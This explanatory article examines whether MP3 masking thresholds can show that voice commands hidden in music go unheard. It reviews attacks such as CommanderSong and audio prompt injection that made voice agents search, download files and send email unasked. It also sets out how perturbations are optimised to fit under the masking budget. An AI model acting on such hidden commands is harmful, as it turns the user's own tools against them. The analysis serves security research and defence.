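# Masking thresholds from audio coding as a test of whether voice commands hidden in music go unnoticed

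## What does it mean for a voice command hidden in music to go unnoticed?

A hidden voice command is an instruction that a machine recovers from a recording while listeners, the attacker hopes, notice nothing. Any recording can carry one, but songs work well because people play them everywhere and rarely listen for faults. The attacker hides the command by adding a computed sound to the song. This added sound, the difference between the altered song and the original, is called the perturbation.

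Audio engineers already have a way to predict whether people will hear an added sound. Codecs such as MP3 shrink a recording by discarding detail that listeners wouldn't hear. They find that detail by computing a masking threshold for each moment and frequency. An added sound below this threshold should be inaudible because louder sound nearby covers it. The same calculation might show whether a hidden command will go unnoticed.

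*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with three parties: a user, an assistant that processes the user's audio, and an adversary who tampers with that audio beforehand. A masking threshold describes only what the human listener, in this case the user, can hear. It comes from experiments on human hearing and contains no information about how the software that processes the song handles faint sounds.

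### How a machine turns sound into words

A recogniser, or automatic speech recognition system, converts a waveform into text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the usual steps. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, for example 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. It computes the energy at each frequency in each frame, and the results, placed side by side, form a spectrogram. It then pools the energies into bands (typically 80 or 128) and takes the logarithm of each band's energy. A neural network turns this sequence of log energies into text, one letter or word fragment at a time.

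Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that researchers attacked in 2018, splits the last step in two. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) explains that Kaldi's network only estimates the probability of each of many small units of speech, frame by frame. A search through a graph of pronunciations, vocabulary and grammar then finds the most likely words.

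Some recognisers filter the sound first. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes a stage that removes frequencies outside the range of the voice and sections too quiet to contain speech. This crude filtering does not estimate what a person would hear.

An attacker starts with a song, *x*, and searches for a small perturbation, *δ*, to add to it. The altered song is *x′* = *x* + *δ*, and the attacker wants the recogniser's output, *F*(*x′*), to be the command. A *δ* found this way is called an adversarial perturbation. The search uses the same method as neural network training, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps until the output matches the right answer. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the sound instead, and each step brings the output a little closer to the command.

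The attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate those steps exactly. A white-box attacker has these parameters and knows the rest of the system. A black-box attacker can only submit audio and observe the output. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and plans around it, so a defence tested only against attackers unaware of it has not been tested much. Chen and colleagues built a detector that compares the weight a model gives to the audio with the weight it gives to the user's own request, and it caught 93% of their attacks. When they weakened the effect that the detector relies on, it caught 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

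A speech recogniser only produces text, but an audio-language model can also respond to what it hears. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the three components of such a model: an encoder that extracts features from sound, a projector that converts them into a form a language model accepts, and the language model itself. The song therefore enters the same stream as the user's request, and the model can answer or act on either. Some of these models can call tools by writing a short structured instruction that other software carries out, such as a web search. Older assistants first transcribed the audio with a recogniser, but an end-to-end model doesn't need a transcript, so there may be none to check.

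### Decibels, signal-to-noise ratio and word error rate

Decibels (dB) express ratios on a logarithmic scale. Each increase of 10 dB multiplies energy by ten, so a sound 20 dB above another has a hundred times its energy.

The signal-to-noise ratio applies this scale to the song and the perturbation:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (energy of the song / energy of the perturbation)

If the song has a thousand times the perturbation's energy, the ratio is 30 dB. A higher ratio means the perturbation is quieter relative to the song. Some papers reverse the comparison. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the level of the perturbation relative to the original, so its figures are negative, and lower ones mean a quieter perturbation.

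The ratio is a single figure for a whole stretch of audio, so a hiss counts the same in the pause between two notes as it does under a cymbal crash, although a listener might hear it only in the pause. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of limits on how far each sample of the waveform may move, which is that a perturbation that is small by that measure can be plainly audible and a large one can be completely masked. A masking threshold is attractive because it varies with both time and frequency.

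A recogniser's word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. If someone says "open the front door" and the recogniser returns "open a door", that is one substitution and one deletion in four words, or 50%. Enough insertions can push the rate above 100%. According to Jurafsky and Martin, good systems have rates of about 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

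In work on attacks, an error rate can only be interpreted if the reference text is known. Xie and colleagues wanted to garble live speech, so they measured errors against what the speaker had said, and raised the error rate from about 2% to 35.6% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Someone hiding a command wants an error rate of zero, measured against a text they chose themselves.

### Three meanings of "unnoticed"

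People who write about these attacks use "unnoticed", "imperceptible" and "stealthy" rather loosely, to cover at least three different conditions. A command can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

The strictest meaning is that the altered song is *indistinguishable* from the original, even for a listener who can play the two side by side. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested for this by asking people to pick out the original from a pair and to judge whether two clips were identical. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, doubt that anyone could fully verify it, because it would have to hold for every listener, volume setting, piece of equipment and kind of background noise.

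A victim normally has no original to compare with, so the altered song needs to be *plausible*, meaning that it raises no suspicion when heard alone. The term comes from Travers and colleagues, who call a recording plausible if people trained to recognise abnormal inputs think it could have come from a natural source, such as a noisy phone line. Plausibility depends on the setting. A song is ordinary in a café, but a bank's fraud investigators would be suspicious if they heard one in place of a customer's voice, however clean it sounded. When Travers and colleagues played clips from one song-based attack to online workers they had given minimal training, the workers flagged the clips as abnormal 93.7% of the time.

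The weakest condition is that the command is *unintelligible*. The listener may hear a hiss or a chirp, and may find it odd, but cannot make out the words. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) tested this separately from plausibility. It first asked participants whether they had heard anything abnormal, then told them that the clip contained a voice and asked whether they had heard any words. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) also asked separately whether a single clip sounded clean and what words people heard in it.

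A masking threshold directly tests only whether listeners can tell the altered song from the original. If the perturbation stays below the threshold throughout, and is inaudible as predicted, the two songs sound the same. The altered song is then as plausible as the original, and listeners can't understand the command because they can't hear it.

A perturbation above the masking threshold is probably audible, but that doesn't show that listeners will notice a command. Whether they blame a cheap loudspeaker or make out a sentence in the noise depends on expectation, attention and how people understand speech, none of which a codec needs to model. A hidden command can therefore far exceed the threshold without anyone in the room recognizing it as a command.

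### From noise to songs

*Cocaine Noodles*, an early paper on these attacks, showed that machines can interpret some audio as speech while people perceive it as another kind of noise. Carlini and colleagues followed in 2016 with commands that listeners found much harder to understand.

Their white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser, shortened phonemes, the smallest units of speech sound. A phoneme might last a dozen frames in normal speech, but the attack aimed for four, because Sphinx is fairly insensitive to duration and people are not. Sphinx recognised one such command 82 times out of 100 when it was played through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. Online workers produced 377 transcriptions of the white-box commands, and only one captured the meaning.

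These sounds were clearly audible. But when the researchers placed one between two ordinary spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most seem to have taken it for something other than speech. Although the commands were unintelligible, Schönherr and colleagues remarked that such noise might make a thoughtful listener suspicious. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, classes this kind of noise separately from "clean" attacks, which add a faint perturbation to something like music.

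Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid the command in songs. They ran a song and a synthetic voice speaking the command through Kaldi separately, and recorded the unit of speech to which its network gave the highest probability in each frame. Then they altered the song step by step until its sequence of units matched the command's. They also trimmed repeated frames from the command, reasoning that people need six or more frames to make out a phoneme, while most recognisers need three or four. For playback through a loudspeaker, they added random noise while altering the song so that the command would still be recognised despite distortion from real equipment.

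The researchers hid 12 commands, such as "Echo open the front door", in 26 songs, making more than 200 altered songs. They tested some by feeding the file straight into Kaldi, and others by playing them through a loudspeaker and recording them on a phone 1.5 metres away.

| | File fed directly to Kaldi | Played through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the command recognised | 100% | 60–96% |
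| Signal-to-noise ratio | 14–18.6 dB | 1.3–1.7 dB |
| Listeners who heard something abnormal | 15–28%, depending on genre | 65% on average |
| Listeners who recognised the command | none | none |

In the loudspeaker versions, at 1.3 to 1.7 dB, the perturbation has roughly 70% of the song's energy, compared with about 4% at 14 dB. Yuan and colleagues call it "slightly bigger", which seems to understate the difference. Most listeners heard something wrong, but none recovered a word of the command. About 40% attributed the noise to the loudspeaker or to something like a radio, and only 2.2% to the song itself. Those who blamed the equipment had a plausible explanation for the perturbation even though they could hear it.

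These figures come from a survey that paid 204 participants 30 cents each to judge 26 clips of about 20 seconds. The clips add up to nearly nine minutes of audio, yet the survey reportedly took five to six, so many people cannot have heard every clip to the end. All 26 clips were altered, so there is no way to tell how many listeners would have called an untouched song abnormal. The finding that nobody understood the command is more reliable than the percentages above, though hurried listening would make the commands seem better hidden by either measure.

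CommanderSong capped how far the perturbation could move the waveform at any instant, using the same cap in loud and quiet passages. It did not use a model of hearing. Schönherr and colleagues pointed out this omission the same year and proposed using MP3's masking thresholds to decide where to add sound.

### What a masking threshold would have to predict

In 2018, the most harmful CommanderSong commands were instructions for a smart speaker to open a door or make a credit card payment. By 2026, Chen and colleagues could use altered audio to make commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI run searches, download files and send email without the user asking. The tools an agent can use now determine what an attacker can gain.

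Listeners have also become a less dependable safeguard. Someone who hears a phone accept a strange command can cancel it. But people now upload recordings for a model to summarise, and some agents fetch audio from web pages and messages on their own. In these cases, perhaps nobody listens to the song, and then it makes no difference whether a listener would have noticed the command.

A masking threshold could therefore be used to predict whether listeners will notice that a song has been altered, or to show that a recording is safe, in the sense that no machine will detect a command in it. The first use is close to what codec designers built thresholds for, and experiments with people can check the predictions, on headphones and in ordinary rooms. The second would require a model of human hearing to predict what software will detect, and no listening test can show that it does.

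## How does an audio codec work out what listeners cannot hear?

MP3, formally Layer III of the MPEG-1 audio standard, saves space by splitting music into frequency components and storing them as rounded numbers. The rounding errors are heard as noise on playback if they are large enough, and coarser rounding makes more noise. The masking threshold sets how coarse the rounding can be before listeners hear the noise. The encoder computes this threshold with a psychoacoustic model, which is a model of how people perceive sound.

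The standard includes two such models. It recommends model 2 for MP3 (Painter and Spanias, 2000, *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*), but model 1 is easier to follow, and its formulas are close to the ones attackers later borrowed. *Digital Audio* (Baldussi, 1995) reproduces the version of model 1 in MPEG-2, the successor standard, which has small changes for lower sampling rates. A single 70 dB tone at 1 kHz, close to a soprano's high C, can show most of what the model does.

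### From waveform to sound pressure level

Model 1 takes a short stretch of the recording, 512 samples in Layer I and 1,024 in Layer II. At the compact disc rate of 44,100 samples a second, these last 11.6 and 23.2 milliseconds. Cutting a waveform off abruptly would create frequencies that weren't in the music, so the encoder fades each stretch in and out with a Hann window, a smooth hump that falls to zero at both ends. Apart from a constant factor, the window is

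h(l) = ½ [1 − cos(2πl / (N − 1))]

where N is the number of samples and l counts through them. A Fourier transform then gives the level at each frequency:

X(k) = 10 log₁₀ |(1/N) Σ h(l) s(l) e^(−2πikl/N)|²

Here s(l) is the recording and X(k) is the level, in decibels, of frequency line k. With 512 samples, the lines are 86 Hz apart.

These levels describe values in a file, but hearing depends on physical sound pressure. Engineers measure that in dB SPL, a scale whose zero lies near the quietest tone a person can hear. The conversion depends on the listener's volume setting, which isn't available to the encoder, so it must assume a playback level. ISO's *Coding of Moving Pictures and Associated Audio for Digital Storage Media* (1991), a committee draft of the standard, shifts the spectrum so that the maximum corresponds to 96 dB SPL. Painter and Spanias describe a version that puts a full-scale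 tone, the loudest the file format can hold, near 90 dB SPL. The smallest step of a 16-bit recording then falls near 0 dB SPL.

Once the levels are on this scale, the model can compare them with the threshold in quiet, the lowest level at which a tone is audible when nothing else is playing. The standard lists it in tables. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* gives the usual approximation, which with the frequency f in kilohertz is

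T_q(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

The formula gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1 kHz, −5 dB at 3.3 kHz (where the ear is most sensitive) and 66 dB at 16 kHz.

### Finding the maskers

A masker is a sound that makes a quieter sound near it inaudible. Model 1 sorts maskers into tonal and noise-like ones, because noise hides other sounds better than a tone does. It treats a frequency line as tonal if the line is a local peak and stands at least 7 dB above lines slightly further away. In Layer I, that means lines two steps away at low frequencies and up to six steps away at high ones. The model then merges the peak with the line on either side of it into one tonal masker, by adding their energies:

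X_m = 10 log₁₀ [10^(X(k−1)/10) + 10^(X(k)/10) + 10^(X(k+1)/10)]

The model treats the remaining energy as noise and adds it up within each critical band, roughly the range of frequencies that the ear pools together when a listener tries to detect a faint sound. Painter and Spanias describe how experimenters measure a critical band by playing a faint noise between two louder tones and gradually moving the tones apart. The noise stays equally hard to hear until the tones are more than a critical band apart, then becomes much easier to hear. Critical bands are about 100 Hz wide up to 500 Hz, and about a fifth of their centre frequency above that.

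The Bark scale numbers frequencies by critical band, so that one Bark is one band wide anywhere on the scale. With f again in kilohertz,

z(f) = 13 arctan(0.76 f) + 3.5 arctan[(f / 7.5)²]

This puts 1 kHz at 8.5 Bark.

The model then drops any masker below the threshold in quiet, since a sound that nobody can hear won't hide another. Where two tonal maskers lie within half a Bark of each other, it keeps the stronger. In a frame of pop music that Painter and Spanias work through, these rules remove two faint high-frequency noise maskers and one of two tones near 20 Bark. The model also calculates thresholds at only 106 of the 256 frequency lines, skipping more at high frequencies.

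Some of these shortcuts reduce accuracy. Pan (1995) points out in *A Tutorial on MPEG/Audio Compression* that model 1 treats all the noise in a critical band as if it were at a single frequency. High critical bands are several kilohertz wide, so the masking estimate can be poor far from that frequency within the band.

### How far masking spreads

Each masker raises the threshold at its own frequency and, by smaller amounts, at frequencies around it. For a masker of level X at z Bark, the threshold at a distance of d Bark is

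T = X + a + v

The term a is the drop from the masker's level to the threshold at its own frequency:

a = −6.025 − 0.275 z for a tone

a = −2.025 − 0.175 z for noise

The term v is the further drop with distance, where negative d means a frequency lower than the masker's:

| Distance d, in Bark | v, in dB |
|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 17(d + 1) − (0.4X + 6) |
| −1 to 0 | (0.4X + 6) d |
| 0 to 1 | −17 d |
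| 1 to 8 | −(d − 1)(17 − 0.15X) − 17 |

Beyond these distances the model ignores the masker, to save computation.

For the 70 dB tone at 8.5 Bark, a is −6.025 − 2.34, or about −8.4 dB, so the threshold at 1 kHz is 61.6 dB. One Bark above the tone, the threshold is 17 dB lower, at 44.6 dB. Beyond that it falls by 17 − 0.15 × 70 = 6.5 dB per Bark, reaching 38.1 dB two Barks above the tone. One Bark below the tone, the threshold is 0.4 × 70 + 6 = 34 dB lower than at the tone, or 27.6 dB.

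| Frequency | Distance from masker | 70 dB tone, model 1 | 70 dB noise, model 1 | 70 dB tone, two-slope version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 1 Bark below | 27.6 dB | 32.5 dB | 34.6 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | none | 61.6 dB | 66.5 dB | 61.6 dB |
| 1,160 Hz | 1 Bark above | 44.6 dB | 49.5 dB | 45.7 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 2 Bark above | 38.1 dB | 43.0 dB | 29.8 dB |

The last column uses the simplified spreading function from *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples*, which has one straight slope on each side of the masker. That paper also treats every masker as a tone, to be sure that the threshold is low enough. This is cautious for noisy music, but one Bark below the tone the simplified version allows 7 dB more than model 1 does. (*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* keeps tonal and noise-like maskers apart, as the standard does.)

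The table shows that masking reaches much further up in frequency than down. This is because the basilar membrane, a strip in the inner ear, responds to high frequencies near the end where sound enters and to low frequencies further along. The wave from a low tone crosses the high-frequency region, builds to a peak, and then dies out quickly. It can therefore make higher sounds harder to detect, but it hardly reaches the places that respond to lower ones.

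Masking spreads further up in frequency as a sound gets louder. If the tone rises by 20 dB, to 90 dB, the threshold two Barks above it rises by 23 dB, while the threshold one Bark below it rises by only 12 dB. The 12 dB figure seems to be a quirk of the formula. According to the review *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* (2019), the slope on the low-frequency side hardly changes with level in real listeners, so the threshold there should rise by about 20 dB, like the tone.

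### Why noise hides more than a tone

A noise-like masker at 70 dB gives a threshold about 5 dB higher than a tone at the same level does. Experiments have found a much larger difference. In one that Painter and Spanias cite, a band of noise at 80 dB hid a tone of up to 76 dB. In another, an 80 dB tone at 1 kHz hid noise only up to 56 dB, which is 20 dB lower. One likely reason is that a pure tone is steady, so a little added noise makes it sound rough. Noise already fluctuates, so a faint tone within it is harder to notice.

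For a tone at 1 kHz, model 1 puts the threshold 8.4 dB below the tone, whereas that experiment found a gap of 24 dB. The encoder makes up some of this difference in a later step. The codec divides the spectrum into 32 equal subbands, and model 1 applies the lowest threshold in each subband to the whole subband. At the compact disc sampling rate, the subband containing 1 kHz starts near 690 Hz, where the threshold from the tone has dropped to about 7 dB. Unless other sounds raise the threshold there, the encoder therefore uses a limit far below 61.6 dB. Comparing a perturbation with the threshold at each spectral line separately, as *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples* does, loses that margin.

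Model 1 also classifies only the maskers as tones or noise, not the added sound, though the type of added sound matters too. Painter and Spanias report that one study of wide-band noises found a gap of nearly 26 dB when noise masked other noise, compared with the 4 dB for noise masking a tone. They also cite work suggesting that energy alone may predict masking well only when the masker covers at least as wide a range of frequencies as the sound it masks.

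### Adding everything up

To get one threshold for the whole spectrum, the model converts the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet from decibels to energies, adds them, and converts back:

T_global = 10 log₁₀ [10^(T_q/10) + Σ 10^(T_tone/10) + Σ 10^(T_noise/10)]

One sum covers all the tonal maskers and the other covers all the noise-like maskers. Two maskers that each give a threshold of 50 dB at some frequency give a combined threshold of 53 dB there. The threshold in quiet is about 3 dB near the 1 kHz tone and makes no practical difference there, but in a pause or at very high frequencies it may be the only contribution left.

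In the pop music frame, the signal-to-noise ratio needed to keep the noise inaudible ranged from less than 3 dB in some parts of the spectrum to more than 20 dB in others. Some of the highest frequencies in the music were below the masking threshold, so an encoder could leave them out. Calculating how much sound would fit under the threshold over a whole song is a separate step.

### How model 2 differs

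Model 2 doesn't sort the spectrum into tones and noise. It estimates how tone-like each part is, on a scale from 0 to 1, by checking how well the recent past predicts the present. For every frequency line it extrapolates the amplitude r and the phase φ in a straight line from the previous two blocks:

r_predicted = 2r(t−1) − r(t−2)

φ_predicted = 2φ(t−1) − φ(t−2)

A steady tone follows the prediction closely and noise doesn't. The distance between the predicted and actual values gives a measure of unpredictability, c. The model averages c over narrow frequency partitions, about a third of a critical band wide, weighting it by energy and letting it spread to neighbouring partitions as masking does. In the version that ISO's draft adapts for Layer III, the tonality of a partition is then

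t = −0.299 − 0.43 ln(c)

with values outside the range cut off at 0 and 1. The gap between the music and the threshold, in decibels, follows from the tonality:

gap = 29 t + 6 (1 − t)

The model spreads and normalises the energy in a partition, then subtracts a gap to get the threshold. The gap is 29 dB for a pure tone and 6 dB for pure noise, except at low frequencies, where the draft sets a larger minimum.

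For the 70 dB tone at 1 kHz, model 2 gives a threshold of about 40 dB in the tone's own partition, while model 1 gives 61.6 dB. The two models are in the same standard but differ by about 20 dB on how much noise a simple tone can hide. Model 2 is much closer to the experiment in which the gap was 24 dB, though it allows slightly less noise.

ISO's draft of model 2 measures unpredictability only for the first 206 frequency lines and fixes it at 0.4 for the rest, which are those above about 8.9 kHz at the CD sampling rate. The tonality there comes out near 0.1 whatever is playing, so a whistle at 10 kHz gets a gap of about 8 dB, as if it were mostly noise. Model 2 also uses the same shape of spreading function for loud and quiet maskers, whereas model 1 widens it on the high side as the level rises.

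Newer codecs can set thresholds without using tonality. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* describes an efficient design that starts with a gap of 29 dB for every kind of sound, which would put the threshold for the example tone at 41 dB. The design relaxes the thresholds only when the encoder runs short of bits.

### Before and after a loud sound

Masking also works across short gaps in time. After a loud sound stops, it can hide quieter ones for another 50 to 300 milliseconds, depending on how loud it was and how long it lasted. It can also hide a sound that came just before it, but Painter and Spanias put the useful part of this effect at only 1 to 2 milliseconds. In one study they cite, the masking threshold 2 milliseconds before the loud sound began was 25 dB lower than during it. Researchers disagree about how long this backward masking lasts, and the amount they measure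 depends heavily on how much training listeners have had.

Backward masking is shorter than forward masking, which causes a problem for codecs. An encoder rounds frequency components that each span a whole block of sound, so the rounding noise spans the whole block too. Suppose a block begins with silence and ends with the strike of a castanet. The block as a whole is loud, so the model computes a high threshold and the encoder adds a lot of noise. Some of that noise falls in the silence, too long before the strike for backward masking to hide it. Engineers call this a pre-echo.

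A long block in MP3 covers 1,152 samples, or 26 milliseconds at the compact disc rate. When the encoder detects a sudden onset, it can switch to three short, overlapping blocks of 384 samples, or 8.7 milliseconds each. This keeps the noise closer to the onset, but each short block still lasts several times longer than backward masking. For short blocks, the draft uses a fixed gap from a table instead of calculating tonality.

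To decide when to switch, the encoder computes the perceptual entropy, an estimate of how many bits the block would need to keep its noise below the threshold. ISO's draft switches to short blocks when this exceeds 1,800. An onset raises the estimate because of a second precaution, pre-echo control, which limits how quickly the threshold can rise from one block to the next. In the draft, the threshold's energy can be no more than twice that of the last block (3 dB higher) or sixteen times that of the block before it (12 dB higher), though it never has to go below the threshold in quiet. At the castanet strike, the sound's energy jumps while these limits hold the threshold down, so the estimated number of bits rises sharply. MP3 encoders can also save unused bits from easy passages and use them at such moments.

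A loud sound masks quieter sounds for far longer after it than before it, but neither model includes this later masking in its thresholds. An encoder can still use it. Pan gives the example of Layer II, where the encoder may use one scale factor for three successive groups of samples when temporal masking is likely to hide the extra error. For most other purposes, though, the threshold just after a drum hit is stricter than it needs to be.

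The computed masking threshold can be too lenient just before a loud sound, particularly without pre-echo control. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples* computes its thresholds over windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds at its recordings' 16 kHz sample rate, and describes no pre-echo control. A perturbation can therefore stay below the computed threshold and still be audible in the quiet moment before the loud sound.

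### Spending bits to keep noise below the threshold

The psychoacoustic model passes its result to the rest of the encoder as a signal-to-mask ratio for each band, which is the level of the music minus the threshold. Subtracting the signal-to-noise ratio that the rounding achieves gives the noise-to-mask ratio:

NMR = noise level − threshold = SMR − SNR

A value below zero predicts that the noise is inaudible. (Pan uses the same quantity with its sign reversed and calls it the mask-to-noise ratio.)

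Each extra bit per number halves the size of the rounding step and lowers the noise by about 6 dB. In a band where the music is at 70 dB and the threshold is at 50 dB, rounding that gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB puts the noise at 55 dB. The noise-to-mask ratio is then +5 dB, so a listener will probably hear the noise. One more bit per number lowers this ratio to about −1 dB, and the noise should become inaudible. Any further bits are more useful in other bands where noise is still audible.

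In Layers I and II, the encoder finds the band with the worst noise-to-mask ratio, gives it more bits, recalculates and repeats until no bits are left. MP3 uses two nested loops. The inner loop rounds the whole spectrum more and more coarsely until the block fits into the available bits. The outer loop then measures the noise in each band. If the noise exceeds the band's threshold, the loop multiplies the band's values by √2 (or by 2, in a coarser setting) before the spectrum is rounded again. The decoder later divides by the same factor, which shrinks the noise in that band. The encoder stops when the noise in every band is below its threshold, or when it has amplified all the bands or reached the amplification limit for one of them. In the last two cases, some noise may remain audible, which happens often at low bit rates.

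During the development of the standard, the MPEG committee compressed stereo recordings that were difficult to compress to a sixth of their size. Pan reports that expert listeners in ideal conditions could not reliably tell the results from the originals. This is good evidence that a codec with enough bits can hide its own noise, but weaker evidence of exactly where the threshold lies, because the test doesn't show how far below the audible level the noise was.

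Different MP3 encoders can compute different masking thresholds for the same song. ISO/IEC's *Coding of moving pictures and associated audio for digital storage media* (1993), the published standard, fixes the format of the compressed file and how a decoder must read it. The encoding algorithm "is not standardized", and both psychoacoustic models are in an annex that is for information only. A manufacturer can change the constants, write a new model, or, as Pan notes, leave the model out when bits are plentiful. A claim that a perturbation is below the masking threshold therefore depends on which model was used, which constants were chosen, and what playback level was assumed.

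### What the calculation takes for granted

Both models describe an average listener under fixed conditions. The approximation for the threshold in quiet represents a young person with acute hearing, so it overestimates what most people can hear. Masking thresholds are averages over the people in the experiments, so some listeners will hear sounds below them.

The assumed playback level matters most where the music is quiet. Turning up the volume raises the music and the added sound together, so a loud passage still hides roughly what it hid before, but the threshold in quiet stays the same. If a perturbation reaches 15 dB SPL at 100 Hz during a pause, it is 8 dB below the threshold there, and turning the volume up by 10 dB makes the perturbation audible. Painter and Spanias consider the usual calibration conservative for quiet to moderate listening, because it already assumes a fairly loud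 setting. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples* sets the strongest component of each recording to 96 dB, which for a faint recording amounts to assuming that the listener has turned up the volume.

Playback equipment can also make the calculation wrong. A phone's loudspeaker may reproduce a bass note so weakly that it no longer hides higher-pitched sounds. According to *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, designers often therefore assume less masking than experiments would justify, which leaves some margin for poor loudspeakers and unusual volume settings.

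The models also treat the added sound as noise unrelated to the music. Adding unrelated noise at 61.6 dB to the 70 dB tone raises the total energy by only 0.6 dB. Adding another 1 kHz tone at 61.6 dB makes the result 2.8 dB louder if its peaks coincide with those of the original tone, and 4.2 dB quieter if they coincide with the troughs. Someone comparing the tone with and without the addition would probably hear either change, although the level of the addition is the same in all three cases. An encoder's rounding errors seldom line up with the music like this, but an attacker computes the perturbation from the song, which makes such alignment more plausible.

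Finally, the basic calculation handles each channel as if the listener had one ear. But people compare the signals at their two ears, which can reveal a sound that either ear alone would miss. In the classic experiment, both ears receive the same noise with a faint tone hidden in it. Inverting the tone at one ear, so that its peaks become troughs, makes it much easier to hear, even though its level hasn't changed at either ear. This effect, binaural unmasking, can lower the threshold by up to about 15 dB at low frequencies.

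When a singer is in the middle of a stereo mix, the voice is almost identical in the left and right channels. If the encoder rounds each channel separately, the rounding noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the noise seems to spread out to the sides, where the voice masks it less well. MP3 encoders can avoid this by coding the sum and the difference of the two channels, which puts most of the noise back in the centre. Likewise, a centred voice masks a perturbation about as well as the model predicts if the perturbation is identical in both channels, but if it differs between them, a listener on headphones may hear it at levels well below the computed threshold.

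## How much inaudible sound can a song hold, and why does a recogniser respond to it?

A codec uses the space below the masking threshold for rounding noise. An attacker can use the same space for sound that steers a recogniser. The masking budget of a song is the set of all perturbations that stay at or below its threshold in every frame and at every frequency. Schönherr and colleagues impose this condition on their attack, and with slightly different symbols it reads

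B(x) = {δ : L_δ(t, k) ≤ θ_x(t, k) for every frame t and frequency line k}

where L_δ is the level of the perturbation in decibels and θ_x is the threshold computed from the original song. In other words, the noise-to-mask ratio is never above zero.

The word "every" makes this strict. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* uses a softer version during its search, which penalises the average excess over the threshold:

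penalty = (1/K) Σ_k max(L_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0)

Each frame has K = 1,025 frequency lines, so a 20 dB excess in one line adds only 0.02 dB to the average, although a listener might well hear it. The penalty is zero only when the whole frame is within the budget.

The budget limits a perturbation's levels but not its phase. If two perturbations are within the budget, so are their average and any quieter copy of either. Their sum may not be, because two perturbations that each reach the threshold can together exceed it by up to 6 dB where their peaks coincide. An attacker therefore can't simply add several hidden commands together.

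### Adding up the budget for a song

To get a total, convert each threshold from decibels to energy and add:

E_max(x) = Σ_t Σ_k 10^(θ_x(t, k)/10)

Dividing the song's energy, summed in the same way, by E_max gives the lowest signal-to-noise ratio that the budget could allow. This figure is optimistic because frames overlap and neighbouring frequency lines share energy, so there may be no waveform that reaches the limit everywhere.

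Playing a song louder raises E_max but hardly changes the ratio, since the song and its threshold rise together. Denser, noisier music does change it. Johnston (1988), in *Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria*, gives a formula that shows by how much. He first measures how flat the spectrum is, by dividing the geometric mean of its energies by their arithmetic mean and converting the result to decibels. A flat spectrum scores 0 dB and counts as pure noise. A score of −60 dB or below counts as a pure tone. With α as the score divided by −60, capped at 1, the gap between the music and the threshold in critical band i is

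gap = α(14.5 + i) + (1 − α) 5.5

Band 9 is centred on 1 kHz, so the gap there runs from 5.5 dB for noise to 23.5 dB for a tone. Johnston reports typical flatness scores for several kinds of sound, and putting them into the formula gives:

| Sound | Flatness | Gap at 1 kHz | Energy that fits, as a share of the band's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0 dB | 5.5 dB | 28% |
| Percussion, at the hit | −5 to −15 dB | 7–10 dB | 10–20% |
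| Telephone speech | −20 to −30 dB | 11.5–14.5 dB | 4–7% |
| Organ or flute | about −60 dB | 23.5 dB | 0.4% |

A cymbal crash can therefore hide more than twenty times as much sound as a flute note of the same level. A rock mix also has sound in most critical bands most of the time. Speech and solo instruments leave bands empty and have pauses, and there the masking threshold drops towards the threshold in quiet.

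When Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi without enforcing any threshold, their perturbations after 500 steps exceeded the masking thresholds by an average of 10.1 dB in speech and 4.9 dB in music. Some of that gap may be unrelated to masking, because an attack on speech must also suppress the words already there.

An attacker can also choose the song to suit the command. Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, first computed a sound that recognisers accepted as a command, then used a psychoacoustic model to search for the music that would mask it best. Most of their volunteers couldn't make out the command, but that doesn't show that the sound itself was inaudible. Adding the music also reduced the success rate against commercial speech services from 82% to 69%.

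### Perceptual entropy

Perceptual entropy, which MP3 encoders use to decide when to switch to short blocks, is another way to measure a recording. Johnston introduced it as a count of the audible detail, in bits, and Painter and Spanias set out the calculation. The threshold allows a total noise energy T_i in critical band i, and the calculation spreads it evenly over the band's k_i frequency lines. Each line has two components, a real and an imaginary part. Rounding one of them to the nearest multiple of a step Δ adds noise with an average energy of Δ²/12, so the largest inaudible step is

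Δ_i = √(6 T_i / k_i)

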